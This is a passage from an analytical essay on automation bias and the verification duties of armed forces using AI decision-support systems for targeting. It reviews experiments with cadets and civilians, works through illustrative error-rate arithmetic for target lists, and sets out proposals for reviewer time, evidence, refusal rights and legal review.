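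Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Neither group distinguished much between a human adviser and an AI.

The last row of the table probably doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They counted participants as averse if they did not switch answers after correct advice, which appears to include everyone whose first answer was already correct. About half the rounds contained correct advice, so 44 per cent of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets who got 77 per cent right in practice can't have been wrongly rejecting advice that often. The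 researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets can show a low rate of automation bias and still miss many of the machine's errors. If they were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they would have misidentified the aircraft on their own in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds with wrong AI advice, and the advice would have matched their mistake. Adding the 20 rounds in which the advice changed their minds gives 79 uncorrected errors and a detection rate of about 69 per cent. On these rough numbers, cadets missed three-quarters of the uncorrected errors because they could not tell the aircraft apart well enough, rather than because they deferred to the machine.

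### What military training changed

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, and West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more wary of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the young members of the public clearly tended to agree.

But the two groups differed in many other ways. West Point selects its students, the cadets were mostly men, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, which suggests that many of them either could not do the task or were not trying. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of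 AI, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after adjustment for the other factors, which counts somewhat against the idea that lessons about AI caused the gap. The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused it.

### Advice that nobody can check

Two experiments with civilians produced much more alarming figures. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were choosing targets for drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether the symbol had marked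 enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted participants' identifications, they reversed them 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, and 67 per cent of the time in the second, with 423 people online. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of rounds in the laboratory and 65 per cent online. After contradictory advice, accuracy fell to 54 per cent in the laboratory and 41 per cent online, which was worse than chance.

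Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and whether it looked human, made less difference than how confident people were in their original answer. In the first experiment, those who gave in had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who held firm. Participants were also less willing to abandon a first judgement that the people in the image were civilians than one that they were enemies, so the reluctance to kill had some effect, though not enough to make the advice harmless.

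These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the aircraft task. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed, whereas the 18 per cent for the public at the aircraft task includes rounds in which the person was already wrong and the AI agreed. Even so, a difference between the tasks would explain much of the gap, because people can check an aircraft's outline against a guide but can't check a symbol that has disappeared. Participants who thought the robot was better at the task than they were, as the online group did on average, therefore had some reason to defer. They had less excuse for not questioning a robot that had told them it was fallible and then contradicted them half the time.

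Both situations occur in targeting. An analyst can check one of Maven's yellow boxes by looking at the vehicle inside it, as the cadets could look at the wings. An officer who receives a score of 80 without the records behind it has no more information than the people arguing with the robot, and has not even formed a first impression of the man.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

The largest military study points towards aversion. It is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

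Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says the team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars have repeated the untested "rubber stamp" assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

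The complaint is fair, and the result should make critics more careful. It is good evidence that Israeli personnel don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to an analyst's. But comparing approval rates doesn't show how many wrong targets people catch. Suppose ten of every hundred proposals from each source are wrong, and officers approve 90 of every hundred from analysts and 80 of every hundred from software. If the ten extra refusals are all of correct targets, the officers have been warier of the software without protecting any more civilians. Officers could also trust analysts too much, in which case the same level of trust in software would be a poor goal.

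The result also does not contradict B., who said that checks lapsed as officers came to trust Lavender. People could be suspicious of an unfamiliar system in an experiment but become indifferent after using it for several weeks. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations, and wants research on the conditions that move people from trusting a system too little to trusting it too much, or the reverse.

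Australian officer cadets almost entirely ignored the machine's advice in experiments from August and September 2024, described by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone appeared and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. A text label in the style of image-recognition software was correct in some clips, wrong in others and absent from the rest.

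The labels had no statistically significant effect on the 54 cadets in the first round. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for 27 new cadets. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference. With so few people, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

In one series of clips the camera had an unusual shape. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a man in military clothing carried a rifle in the clear footage, and 32 per cent when he carried the camera. So the cadets would usually have shot the man with the camera, and correct labels did not measurably help them. They also remained confident when they were wrong. Many said afterwards that they had stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. This was sensible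 when half the labels were wrong, but it meant they also disregarded the accurate ones.

### Three months with the same adviser

Most of these participants used their machine for a few minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 American military cadets who had spent three months in a command-and-control simulation with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

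At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Of the five options, the one with the fewest total deaths sacrificed all the civilians and saved all the soldiers. After each cadet made a first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the cadet chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

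The first piece of advice led 30 cadets, or 48 per cent, to change their decisions, and it made almost no difference whether the advice came from the robot or the person. Of those 30, 28 changed their decisions again after the second piece of advice. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original decision, and most of the others ended up more protective of civilians than at first.

These trade-offs have no correct answer, and experts disagree widely about them even without an adviser, so the results can't show that cadets followed wrong advice. The results do show that a recommendation can shift how someone weighs civilian lives, which matters for proportionality. Very few cadets explained their choices as obedience. Instead, they gave moral reasons that matched the advice they had just received, so a reviewer of the file would have seen what looked like an independent justification.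 Because every cadet had worked with an adviser for three months, the design can't show whether familiarity made the advice more persuasive.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

| Experiment | How often the machine was wrong | What people could check it against | Exposure to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | About half the time | A guide to three features | Ten rounds |
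| Holbrook and colleagues | About half the time | Their memory | Twelve rounds |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Half of the labels | The video | Twelve clips |
| Tossell and colleagues | No correct answer | Their own values | Three months |

The error rates are the biggest obstacle to applying these results. No armed force would knowingly field a system that was wrong half the time, and people who constantly meet errors have good reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. So if an army improves its software, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, though the total number of wrong targets approved could still fall.

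Rare errors also take a long time to study. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, researchers need 5,000 reviews to see how people handle 100 wrong ones. At five minutes per review, that takes more than 400 hours of officers' time, whereas a typical cadet spent 12 minutes on the aircraft survey. An armed force could collect this evidence far more easily than a university, because its officers already review such proposals.

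Mistakes in these experiments don't kill anyone, and it is hard to say in which direction that biases the results. *The Development of Overtrust*, a study of people's trust in a robot, raises this problem with an imaginary cat that might die if the robot was wrong, and asks whether participants would have made the same choice if it had been their own pet. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, but they might also make the officer more afraid of letting a militant go. That pressure is missing from a task in which neither mistake has real consequences.

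Participants also decided alone, whereas people in a real cell have colleagues who might notice what they miss. The IDF says its procedures rely on several people examining each target. Additional reviewers help only if they have different information. At Minab, several reviews apparently relied on the same outdated classification, and an experiment on individuals can't measure how often this happens.

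An organisation can lead its staff to approve machine advice uncritically even if they are not biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write standing procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault. They think the early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds for each decision were probably incorrect, and attribute how the system was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If the army did tell officers that they could adopt the list without reading the intelligence, an officer who complied was following an instruction, and a course on automation bias would not have changed much.

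### Which remedies have been measured

The fall from 18.2 per cent among the public to 8.3 per cent among the cadets is the most encouraging figure on training, but it is close to useless as a measure of what training achieves, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. A proper trial would teach a randomly chosen half of a class to look for a system's typical errors, then give everyone the same wrong advice. The aircraft task suggests that such a course should spend as much time on recognising targets as on the psychology of using machines, since cadets would probably have made most of the errors they missed even without the machine.

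The aircraft task, the drone simulation and the three-month study all asked people to judge before they saw the advice. In the drone simulation, people still abandoned their first answer in most of the rounds where the robot disagreed. Judging first may still help, since people who saw the advice at once might have done even worse, but none of the three studies included such a group. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a compulsory period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. If an armed force recorded first judgements, it could also count how often its officers changed their minds to agree with the software.

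The evidence on displaying uncertainty is indirect. Cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, and Kahn and colleagues read this as good calibration. But that adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the description was uninformative. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but a false assurance would have worked on them just as well as a true one. The description also concerned the system as a whole, whereas an officer needs to know how uncertain the system is about a particular house. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues only propose showing this kind of uncertainty in future experiments.

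Explanations have received more attention. In the Israeli experiments, they raised approval of the software's proposals to the level for human analysts' proposals, and the researchers also report more thoughtful evaluation. Higher approval is an improvement only if the additional targets approved are correct. Research outside the military offers some support, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), whose titles state their main findings. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review, warn that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same review found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify an output independently. For a target list, that would favour a link to the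 original recording over a sentence about why the man scored 80.

Giving people more time is the remedy that matters most to the argument about Lavender, but it has the least evidence behind it. The aircraft task used limits of seven and ten seconds, but Kahn and colleagues do not report the effects of each limit separately. Some of the Australian cadets found their 20-second clips too slow, and the researchers think this lack of urgency may be one reason the cadets ignored the labels. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the US Air Force deliberately put planners under time pressure, but the exercise compared them with AI planning tools and did not test whether they caught errors in advice.

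The drone simulation suggests that more time alone may not help reviewers much. Participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked before answering, but most still deferred to a robot whose advice was random, because looking longer could not show them the symbol again. A reviewer with five minutes and only a score would be in much the same position. Five minutes might help much more if the reviewer also had the call recordings and a recent photograph, but no published experiment seems to have compared officers given 20 seconds with such a file to officers given five minutes.

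## Precautions taken before the human reviewer sees a target

If a system proposes 1,000 wrong targets, a reviewer who catches half of them lets 500 through, but only 50 if the system proposes 100. An armed force can therefore protect civilians by reducing the number of wrong targets the system proposes, as well as by improving the review. Wolf finds that lawyers writing about verification have concentrated on the human reviewer. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets also covers the choices people make earlier, when they set up the system. His example is Lavender, as +972 Magazine described it.

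### Where a civilian can enter the list

Wolf divides verification into stages, and a mistake at any of them can put a civilian on the target list.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Available precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: deciding which groups or objects the force may attack | The force counts an armed group's civilian employees as fighters | Gather evidence on what members do, and define the group narrowly |
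| Choice of method | The force picks a fast method that makes more mistakes than a slow one | Compare error rates and use the more accurate method |
| Choice of features | Many civilians share the signs that the system looks for | Measure how often this happens, change the signs or raise the cut-off |
| Classification | The software malfunctions, or the reviewer approves a wrong proposal | Correct the software, and give the reviewer time, data and a separate test |
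| Identification and location | The force has the right name but the wrong man or the wrong house | Require a closer match, or use a more reliable sign of identity |

Wolf sees little sign that armies use software for legal qualification, so he treats that stage as ordinary legal work. But an error at this stage affects everyone in the group being classified. If a force wrongly classifies everyone on a ministry's payroll as a fighter, even a perfectly accurate system will identify all the ministry's clerks as targets.

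Much of the legal literature treats verification as only deciding whether something qualifies as a military objective. Wolf responds with the example of a force that establishes, after careful study, that a factory is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to bomb from a height at which they can't tell it from similar factories nearby. If the pilots then hit the wrong building, the study hasn't protected anyone.

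Software that scores people makes the final check of a target's identity more important. A soldier who sees a man in enemy uniform can tell at once what he is and where he is. A scoring system puts a name on a list before anyone knows where the man is, so someone must later establish that the man in a particular house is the man on the list. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. Sari points out that a headquarters approves a target as it appears in a file, sometimes weeks before the attack. The duty to verify therefore continues until the attacker has matched the file to the actual person or object.

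In the Minab strike, the missiles apparently hit the building they were aimed at, but its classification was years out of date. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* warns that calling this a human error can distract from the collection, analysis and classification before the final decision.

### Signs that stand in for the legal test

Software sometimes identifies a target by what makes it lawful to attack. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, compares any radar signal it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives at the radar if the signal matches. The signal comes from the activity that makes the radar a military objective.

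A proxy feature tends to accompany the legal status but does not determine it. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the armed forces, whatever they wear. Where every army makes its soldiers wear uniforms, the sign is so reliable that an attacker can practically ignore the exceptions. Fighters who hide among civilians avoid such a reliable sign, so the software has to combine many weak ones.

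Wolf imagines ten features, each of which makes it only slightly more likely that a person is a fighter. For someone who shows all ten, the probability might be 90 per cent. For someone who shows nine, it might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing. Some features lower the probability. In one of his examples, being female cuts it from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Weak signs of enemy status mislead when developers don't know the population. In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. They add that a group of men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. Using more signs doesn't always help, because one innocent fact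 can explain several of them. A migrant worker might use prepaid cards, change phones and move house often, all because of his job.

As a precaution, Bruun and Bo propose training the system on data that represent the people among whom the force will use it. They acknowledge that collecting such data may mean more surveillance of those people.

### The cut-off score

Someone also has to decide how closely a person must match. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99 per cent of the people who show every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. If the force requires a full match, one in 100 of the people it flags is not a fighter, and it misses half of all fighters. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians.

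In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are fighters and 980,000 are civilians. At the chosen cut-off, the system flags 90 per cent of the fighters (18,000 people) and 1 per cent of the civilians (9,800 people). Civilians make up 35 per cent of the resulting list of 27,800 people.

The 1 per cent is the false-positive rate, the share of all civilians who are wrongly flagged. The 35 per cent is the share of people on the list who are wrong targets. The two figures differ so much because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to one. A developer could truthfully report an error rate of 1 per cent, and an officer who took this to mean that one name in 100 was wrong would underestimate the share of wrong names 35-fold. The terms are easy to confuse, and Wolf himself defines the "rate of false positives" as a share of civilians but later uses it for a share of the people flagged.

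The next table keeps the same population and adds a stricter and a looser cut-off, again with invented rates.

| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10,000 (50%) | 980 (0.1%) | 9% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 35% |
| Loose | 19,000 (95%) | 29,400 (3%) | 61% |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the loose one adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, so about 95 per cent of the extra names belong to civilians.

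The share of wrong targets can also change even if the software stays the same. If the same system, at the middle cut-off, searched a territory with the same population but only 2,000 fighters, it would flag 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians. The false-positive rate would still be 1 per cent, but 85 per cent of the people flagged would be civilians.

### Two ways to check a proposal

Wolf distinguishes between testing whether a proposed target is plausible and retracing the whole calculation behind it. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at the target and some of the data behind it and judges whether the result looks right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in wartime. The plausibility test depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the system is.

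The reviewer can also check a feature that the system has not used, as officers reportedly did when they confirmed that Lavender's targets were male. For the system that misreads prepaid cards, checking where a man works would catch more errors than confirming his sex. Sari notes that, under the Pentagon's manual, being a male of military age is not a sufficient basis for attack.

Suppose that reviewers in the invented territory detect half of the civilians listed at the middle cut-off and never reject a fighter. They remove 4,900 civilians and leave 4,900 among the 22,900 approved targets. The share of civilians on the list falls from 35 to 21 per cent.

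A second check that caught half of the remaining errors would leave 2,450 civilians among 20,450 names, or 12 per cent. It would probably catch far fewer if both reviewers relied on the same data, as reviewers apparently did at Minab. Denmark's military manual, which Sari cites, calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent of one another.

Reviewers who reject civilians will also reject some fighters. If they wrongly rejected one fighter in ten, the force would lose 1,800 correct targets at the first check, at least until someone found more evidence against them.

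### Weighing lives against military cost

Military disadvantage is no defence for deliberately attacking civilians, but the duty to verify targets extends only to what is feasible. Wolf interprets feasibility as a comparison between the civilians whom a precaution would save from death or injury and its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, greater risk to troops and fighters who escape. In this view, a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, if the humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantages.

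If each check in the invented example takes ten minutes, reviewing all 27,800 names takes about 4,630 hours, or roughly six days' work for 100 reviewers. The review removes 4,900 civilians from the list, which works out to about 57 minutes of staff time per civilian removed. If the force would otherwise have attacked everyone on the list, it would be hard to call that check infeasible. The calculation leaves out relatives who would have died in attacks on those civilians.

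The benefit of a precaution shrinks as the system becomes more accurate. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two targets in ten with one that is wrong about one in 100. Per 1,000 targets, halving the errors saves 100 civilians from wrongful selection by the worse system and five by the better one, so a burdensome precaution might be compulsory for the first and optional for the second. If each check takes ten minutes and half of the errors are detected, removing one civilian from the better system's list takes about 33 hours. That is still not much work to save a life, and a force would need a more serious reason than staff time to skip the check, such as an attack that it could not otherwise stop.

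Wolf doesn't specify how many escaped fighters outweigh one civilian life. He adds in a footnote that the comparison need not follow the proportionality standard, or be a balance at all, but that someone must decide which side prevails. This leaves much to that person's judgement. His test also departs from the usual definition of "feasible" as "practicable", because a force could skip a practicable check if it expected the benefit to be small.

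A minimum standard applies regardless of the military disadvantage of meeting it. Wolf thinks that if a system produces an extremely high share of wrong targets and reviewers don't correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. He gives no figure for "extremely high".

The result also depends on which burdens a force may count. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force can't excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure that it created through its own choice of AI. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, add that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions feasible. On that view, a force whose software has saved 10,000 hours of analysts' work would struggle to argue that it can't spare 4,630 of them for checking.

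### Measuring errors without knowing the truth

Wolf recommends, as a first precaution, measuring how often proxy features produce wrong targets, because a force can't otherwise tell what a further precaution would achieve. This requires ground truth, meaning cases in which the tester already knows the right answer, and such cases are rare in war.

*Skynet Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), shows the difficulty of finding al-Qaeda couriers from the way people in Pakistan used their phones. The agency had records on about 55 million phones and only seven known couriers. Its analysts trained a model on six of the couriers, tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and repeated this for each courier. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the model flagged 0.18 per cent of the other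 phones.

The slides call this a very low false alarm rate, but Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that it means about 99,000 of 55 million phones. If, for illustration, Pakistan had 100 couriers, the list would contain 50 of them, and more than 99.9 per cent of its entries would be false alarms. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", which cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, still about 4,400 phones.

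Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quoted in Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He also warned that the results would be worthless if the agency tested the model on the same records it was trained on. According to the slides, the analysts avoided this second problem by holding back each courier in turn, but the small number of known cases is a serious problem. If a model finds four couriers out of seven, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. The agency had also already found these seven, and couriers who had escaped notice might behave differently.

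The NSA algorithm may only have produced leads for analysts. A security researcher quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* expected, or at least hoped, that people made the final decisions. A list that is mostly wrong can still help analysts choose whom to investigate.

The analysts also assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. This assumption causes little error when couriers are extremely rare, but it would distort a test in the invented territory. A random sample of 10,000 adults there would include about 200 fighters. The system would flag 180 of them and 98 civilians, and a tester who assumed that everyone was a civilian would report a false-positive rate of 2.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

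Staff can estimate the share of wrong targets on a system's list by investigating a random sample of it, as intelligence staff reportedly did with Lavender's list. If 35 per cent of the list is wrong, a sample of 300 names will usually give a result within about five percentage points of the truth. But the sample can't show how many fighters the system missed.

Even a good measurement of the software leaves out the reviewers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey argue that states should test the whole arrangement, including the data, the screen, the staff, the chain of command and the pace of work. In the invented example, a test of the software alone would give 35 per cent, but the share among approved targets could be anything from zero to 35 per cent, depending on the reviewers. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon claim that new tools cut the time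 needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise, but they point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

Human Rights Watch adds that tests and simulations only partly show how a system fails, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

### A list and one man on it

A force that knows its error rates may still not have verified the person it is about to attack. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object, because Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not a category of them. He cites an appeal judgement of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army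 accused of taking part in hostilities.

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out attacks based on mere speculation.

In the invented territory, 65 per cent of the names that pass the middle cut-off belong to fighters, which seems to meet Norway's standard. But 16,820 people pass the middle cut-off and fail the strict one, and 8,820 of them (52 per cent) are civilians. Without further evidence, a man from this group is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, even though most people on the full list are fighters. A force that cited the list's overall accuracy to justify attacking him would be relying on the higher share of fighters among the other people on it.

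Sari thinks it is misguided to look for a fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would create. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) makes the related objection that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgement the law requires. That article is mainly about proportionality, and its objection has less force against the factual side of verification.

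Wolf's proposal partly meets the objection, because he keeps the human reviewer central and the plausibility test concerns one person. Much depends on whether reviewers add their own evidence. If they do, the system has helped analysts by narrowing 1,000,000 adults to 27,800 while keeping nine in ten fighters.

### The accuracy of people

These error rates would be a poor argument against AI if analysts working without it did worse. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that some error is unavoidable in machine learning because its outputs are statistical inferences. An analyst who infers membership from a man's friends and movements can also be wrong, and usually no error rate is recorded. Wolf finds "no intrinsic reason" for software to wrongly flag more civilians than people do. If it wrongly flags fewer, his rule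 on the choice of method favours the software.

A more accurate method can still put more civilians in danger. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 2,000 names, of which 40 per cent are wrong, and the system produces 27,800, of which 35 per cent are wrong. The system's error rate is lower, but it lists 9,800 civilians, compared with the analysts' 800. If the force took only the system's 2,000 highest-scoring names, it would list fewer than 200 civilians, assuming those names are at least as accurate as the list produced by the strict cut-off.

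## Proposed rules for reviewers, armed forces and states

A force that cuts its list to the 2,000 highest-scoring names still has to decide how long an officer spends on each name, which records the officer can open and what happens when the officer rejects a name. The law leaves most of this to the force. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". CNN reported the remark and noted that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in that process they may use AI.

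The ICRC, academics and members of the US Congress have proposed limits on AI-assisted targeting. Most of their proposals add to the human approval that armed forces already require. A force could adopt nearly any of them on paper without changing what its officers do.

### Time, evidence and the right to refuse

The fullest proposals for reviewers are in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations. The ICRC wants users to have enough time to think and to be able to understand the software's output, challenge it, check it against another source and disregard it. It proposes this because one system can now combine analyses that several people used to do separately, such as identifying a vehicle, judging the threat and choosing a weapon, which leaves the user only to approve or reject the finished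 plan.

Protected time would prevent 20-second checks like the one B. described, but its main drawback is that it requires more staff. Fifteen minutes on each of 200 proposals takes 50 hours, so a shift would need seven officers instead of one. The staffing looks manageable even in a large campaign. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that American forces sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, with help from Maven and a government version of the chatbot Grok. Half an hour on each target would have taken 1,000 hours, or about 32 officers working eight-hour shifts for four days. The real number would be higher, because reviewers also need time for the proposals they reject.

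Limiting how many proposals each officer receives works better than locking the "approve" button for fifteen minutes, because it removes the reason to hurry. The lock would achieve little, because an officer with 200 proposals waiting could open several at once and let the timers run.

Commanders object that delay loses battles. A January 2026 War on the Rocks article warns that "slow can be dead" against a comparably strong enemy, and accepts that a force will sometimes need AI's full speed. But urgency depends on the target, so a force can set different minimum review times for moving and fixed targets. The article also gives a military reason to check targets. In large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, decoy artillery and misleading movements reportedly drew one side's strikes away from the real threats, and that side lost about half its forces. An enemy that learns how software ranks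 targets can feed it false ones, which a reviewer with enough time might notice.

The ICRC would also like armed forces to slow the whole process when they can. It notes that a 2016 US Army guide recognised "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. *Losing the Loop*, published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, argues that AI is reducing the friction that used to force people to pause, reflect and take responsibility. A force could restore some friction by delaying strikes on fixed targets for a day or requiring a second signature. Delaying strikes gives up some surprise, and a second signature adds no protection if the second officer signs without opening the file.

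The officer also needs evidence to examine. The ICRC thinks a force is unlikely to meet its legal duty if it relies solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective. Zhou and Greipl want systems designed so that users can compare the output with data from another source. At Minab, a recent picture or a business listing would have been enough for that comparison.

Cross-checking takes analysts' time and, for intercepted calls, people who speak the language. An intelligence service might object that letting more people see raw files puts its informants at risk. But a reviewer's screen could show how old each record is, what type of source it came from and whether two records share an origin, without identifying anyone.

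Giving a reviewing officer time and evidence does little good if the officer can't reject a target. A force that judges its staff by the number of targets they produce discourages rejection, even if its manual permits it. A better rule would refer each rejected target to a more senior commander, who could overrule the officer only by giving a written reason. The commander would make the final decision, so a junior officer could not block an urgent attack. These reviews would take up senior officers' time, and some fighters would escape while they were under way.

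A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the right to refuse is nominal, because the software may have been right. A force could test whether officers catch errors by mixing targets it knows to be wrong into a simulated queue, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. If officers caught 45 of 60 planted targets, their detection rate would be about 75 per cent, give or take 11 points. The planted files would have to describe invented people and places, so that no mistake in the exercise could lead to a strike.

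Reviewers can also lose the skill that all these measures depend on. Dorsey warns that commanders who keep following recommendations get less practice at weighing an attack themselves, and recommends training for as long as a system is in use. Experiments have not yet established how much training helps. Analysts could also stay in practice by preparing one file in twenty without the software, which would show how often they and the software disagree. The cell would produce somewhat less, and the exercise would be pointless if the analysts looked up the software's answer first.

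### Legal review of software that only advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. The position is less clear for software that only advises, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). States have not settled the question, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that decision-support software is a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how a force uses its weapons.

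Zhou and Greipl recommend that states consider reviewing every AI decision-support system that contributes to decisions to use force, at least as good practice. Before a system like Lavender scored anyone, lawyers and engineers would then have to ask whom its developers had counted as militants, how often it was wrong and who would check the results.

A useful review would approve a system only for a stated cut-off score, a stated population and a minimum number of reviewers, and the approval would lapse if the force changed any of them. Reviewing the software alone would not be enough because, if Abraham's sources are right, the trouble with Lavender came largely from a shifting cut-off and hurried human checks.

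Armed forces could reasonably object that software changes every few weeks, and that fully reviewing each update would leave troops using old versions. Lawyers could reserve the full review for changes that affect who or what ends up on the list, and let engineers handle the rest. This is harder with a system that keeps learning during use, because the version the lawyers approved may no longer exist a month later. Zhou and Greipl suggest restricting such systems and confining some software to clearly defined tasks. They urge particular caution where software recommends a course of action or predicts how dangerous someone is.

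Reviewers need good tests to reach sound conclusions, and two of the American bills introduced in 2026 suggest rigorous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic surroundings with civilians present. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its limits on an autonomous weapon only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained human operator's. A force that applied this condition to targeting software would also have to measure its officers' errors, which would be useful in itself.

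Realistic tests are slow and expensive, and a commander may prefer to field a promising tool while the war is still on. Even after testing, according to the ICRC, machine learning systems can fail in ways that nobody could have anticipated. A force therefore has to keep looking for failures after it starts using the software.

### Records that show whether a rule is working

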